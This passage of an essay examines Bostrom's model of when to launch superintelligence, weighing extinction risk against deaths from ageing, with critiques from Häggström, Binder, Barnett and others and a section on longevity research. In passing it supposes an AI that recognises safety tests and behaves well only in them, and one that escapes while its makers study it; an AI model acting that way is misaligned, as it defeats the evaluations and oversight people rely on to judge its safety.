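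Bostrom also allows for caution, since few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. But the degree of caution he takes from health economics is mild, and someone who had it would still accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double their remaining (discounted) life. Assuming this caution, a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, he calculates that people facing a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait 8.4 years. The launch would then have about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

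### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that researchers will learn fastest once they have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it before releasing it. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing before release. In his examples, once the system exists, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If such a system existed today with a risk of 20% or 50%, the best pause would be about 1.3 years. If it were five years away, and research until then would cut the risk by only 5% a year, the best course would be to build it without delay and then take the same 1.3-year pause.

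The figures for this burst of progress are guesses, and researchers would learn less from a system that recognised their tests and behaved well in them. The model also places all the danger at launch. If a superintelligence could escape while its makers were still studying it, hurrying to build it would only bring the danger forward.

A pause of 1.3 years would also be hard to arrange. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause would end by itself when a rival caught up, but he estimates that current leads are only a few months. He also suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. This would be much like the brief reduction in computing power that Buterin proposed.

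Bostrom fears that a longer ban might never end. The people in charge could keep putting off lifting it, like someone who has decided to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. This would be especially likely if they were always healthy enough to expect a few more decades of life.

### Who would die, and who would gain

Bostrom's timing model overstates what a short delay would cost. He assumes that everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. But the 170,000 deaths a day that he quotes come to 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population, because most people alive today are young enough that they are unlikely to die soon. With the real death rate, the best delay for a 20% risk from AI that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to roughly ten years.

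The average also doesn't show that people's interests conflict. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch within about four months. A healthy 20-year-old, who has about one chance in 1,400 of dying in the coming year, would do better to wait decades. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore mean launching sooner, which would risk the lives of children who could safely have waited.

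In a footnote, he lets x stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. The arithmetic is then the same for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for a plan certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that plan, so people evidently care about more than average life expectancy.

The model also assumes that everyone who survives will benefit. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that an AI loyal to a few powerful people might leave everybody else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death.

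### Whether Bostrom changed his mind

Bostrom left out future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. When critics challenged him on LessWrong, he replied that he would not argue that "this is the correct stance". He thought it might be one component of a more plausible view, and that its implications were worth finding out.

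His best-known argument supports much longer delays. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he estimated that humanity could eventually settle enough of the universe to support more than 10^23 people. Each year of delay would therefore be an enormous loss, but the future might last billions of years. If it lasted just one billion, raising humanity's chance of reaching it by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of delay. He concluded that safety matters far more than speed on the impersonal view, which counts possible future people as well as existing ones.

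Bostrom seems to have changed his question more than his answer. His 2003 paper already accepted that people who care only about existing lives should give speed more weight, because existing people have to survive long enough to benefit. His 2026 paper still cites the earlier result that very long delays can be worthwhile on the impersonal view. He had planned to analyse that view as well, but left it for future work that he said might never get done. That choice matters because accelerationists will find the half he published more useful.

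The two views can lead to very different answers even when people agree about the risk. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger from superintelligence with the other dangers that build up while humanity waits. It is best to launch once another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more than those other dangers would lower it. Suppose those dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Humanity should then wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%, compared with about nine years in Bostrom's model. Binder was still surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish people should be willing to accept a higher risk.

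### Whether people would accept the bargain

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He expects others to use Bostrom's calculation to justify reckless policies, and Bostrom to disown those policies by saying he only did a calculation. Bostrom does write that his analysis supports no particular policy. But in his conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this is true only on the person-affecting view, so the complaint about his presentation is fair.

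Häggström, who wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, is also shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent. The surgery analogy makes the omission more obvious, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission. When a LessWrong reader made a similar point, Bostrom replied that a patient decides for himself but can still use an analysis of the risks. This reply defends the analysis, but it doesn't give an AI company permission to act on it.

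The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that ordinary people want more than years of good life, including for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people who want more time for their children may also want a quick cure for their parents. This may be right about relatives who are alive now, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue after them.

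Even a weak wish to help future generations makes the delay much longer. Another reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. If people gave up half of their life expectancy, the delay would be at least 28 years in every case the reader calculated.

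A defender of Bostrom's approach doubted that most people care so much about the distant future, since they are having fewer children and argue mainly about policies for people alive today. The defender also cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when the question was put most simply. This is a good reason not to assume that everyone shares the view Bostrom held in 2003, but it doesn't show that people would risk their own children's lives for a chance to live longer themselves.

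One critic imagined earlier generations reasoning the same way. If ten generations in a row had each accepted a 20% risk of extinction for a chance of immortality, humanity would have had only an 11% chance of surviving all ten gambles. Bostrom could answer that no earlier generation had a realistic chance of ending ageing. Even so, people alive today are lucky that their ancestors considered future generations as well as themselves.

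### Curing ageing by other means

A patient has less reason to risk surgery if a safer treatment may be available soon. Bostrom considers a case in which medicine lowers the death rate to m₁ without superintelligence. For a system that existed today with a 50% risk, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 with a lower discount rate. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, as a reader on LessWrong complained.

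Wood (2026) argues in *Removing the pressure to rush* that the choice between superintelligence and death is a "false binary". He thinks researchers could use biotechnology and today's AI to defeat ageing by repairing the damage that builds up in the body. He also thinks people take risks with AI partly because they have lost hope that this approach could work. He hopes that proof it works in mice would make them more patient.

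The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, where Wood is part-time executive director, gives combinations of treatments to ordinary 18-month-old mice, which would otherwise live to about 30 months on average. It aims to at least double their remaining life, which would be like people treated at 50 living to 110 instead of 80. In its first project, from 2023 to 2025, four treatments worked better together than separately but did not reach that goal. By February 2026, the foundation had begun a pilot for a second project with eight treatments.

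Wood was also asking for donations, and many treatments that work in mice fail in people. In his own illustrative forecast, treatments available in 2040 would reduce people's biological age by at least ten years, far short of a 1,400-year life. Still, more modest progress would reduce how much people lose by waiting. If average remaining life rose from 40 years to 100, the best delay would increase from about nine years to 17, assuming a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year. Bostrom agreed on LessWrong that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline. Supporters of a halt who want to save lives therefore have a strong reason to fund research on ageing.

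### Barnett's case for the present

Barnett goes further than Bostrom by recommending that people alive now be given the most weight. In his January 2026 essay, he argued that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty years, and no government would start a catastrophic war based on a calculation that it would be beneficial over the next billion. He thinks decisions about AI should rest on the same kind of short-term evidence as other decisions.

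He also pointed out that stories about extinction assume extraordinarily capable AI. In Yudkowsky's, for example, the AI quickly develops advanced nanotechnology, and Barnett argued that people could use the same technology to cure ageing. In his view, a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would clearly be worthwhile, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not.

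The death toll can support arguments for or against a delay, depending on how much the delay reduces the risk of extinction. If superintelligence would have saved everyone who died during the wait, a one-year delay would lose 62 million lives. One percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to about 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, so the delay would have to cut the risk by about three-quarters of a point to make up for those deaths. A ten-year delay would lose about 620 million lives, though Barnett puts the figure at nearly a billion. Even on Barnett's terms, a one-year delay is easy to justify for anyone who puts the risk at 20% or more and expects safety research to make steady progress. Barnett opposes it because he accepts neither assumption.

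Barnett's argument from unpredictability is less convincing for extinction than for housing. Nobody knows what people will want in a million years, but we can easily predict that there will be no people then if everyone dies this century. His argument therefore also depends on his claim that a civilisation of AIs could be a worthy replacement, which is itself a very long-term prediction about minds that don't yet exist.

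### Numbers and ethics

Bostrom, Barnett and Yudkowsky all want people now alive to live much longer, so their dispute is largely about how likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone, how quickly research can reduce that risk, and whether medicine could defeat ageing without superintelligence. Better evidence on these questions could narrow their disagreement.

Evidence of that kind cannot settle whether possible future people count, whether the old may put the young at risk, or whether anyone may gamble with other people's lives without their consent. These ethical questions matter most when the risk from AI is moderate. Suppose again that this risk falls by a tenth each year and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity annually. If the risk from AI starts at 1%, it is best to launch within a year, whether we count only existing people or future generations too. If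 it starts at 20%, the best wait is about ten years if we count only existing people, using real death rates, and about 29 years if we also count future generations.
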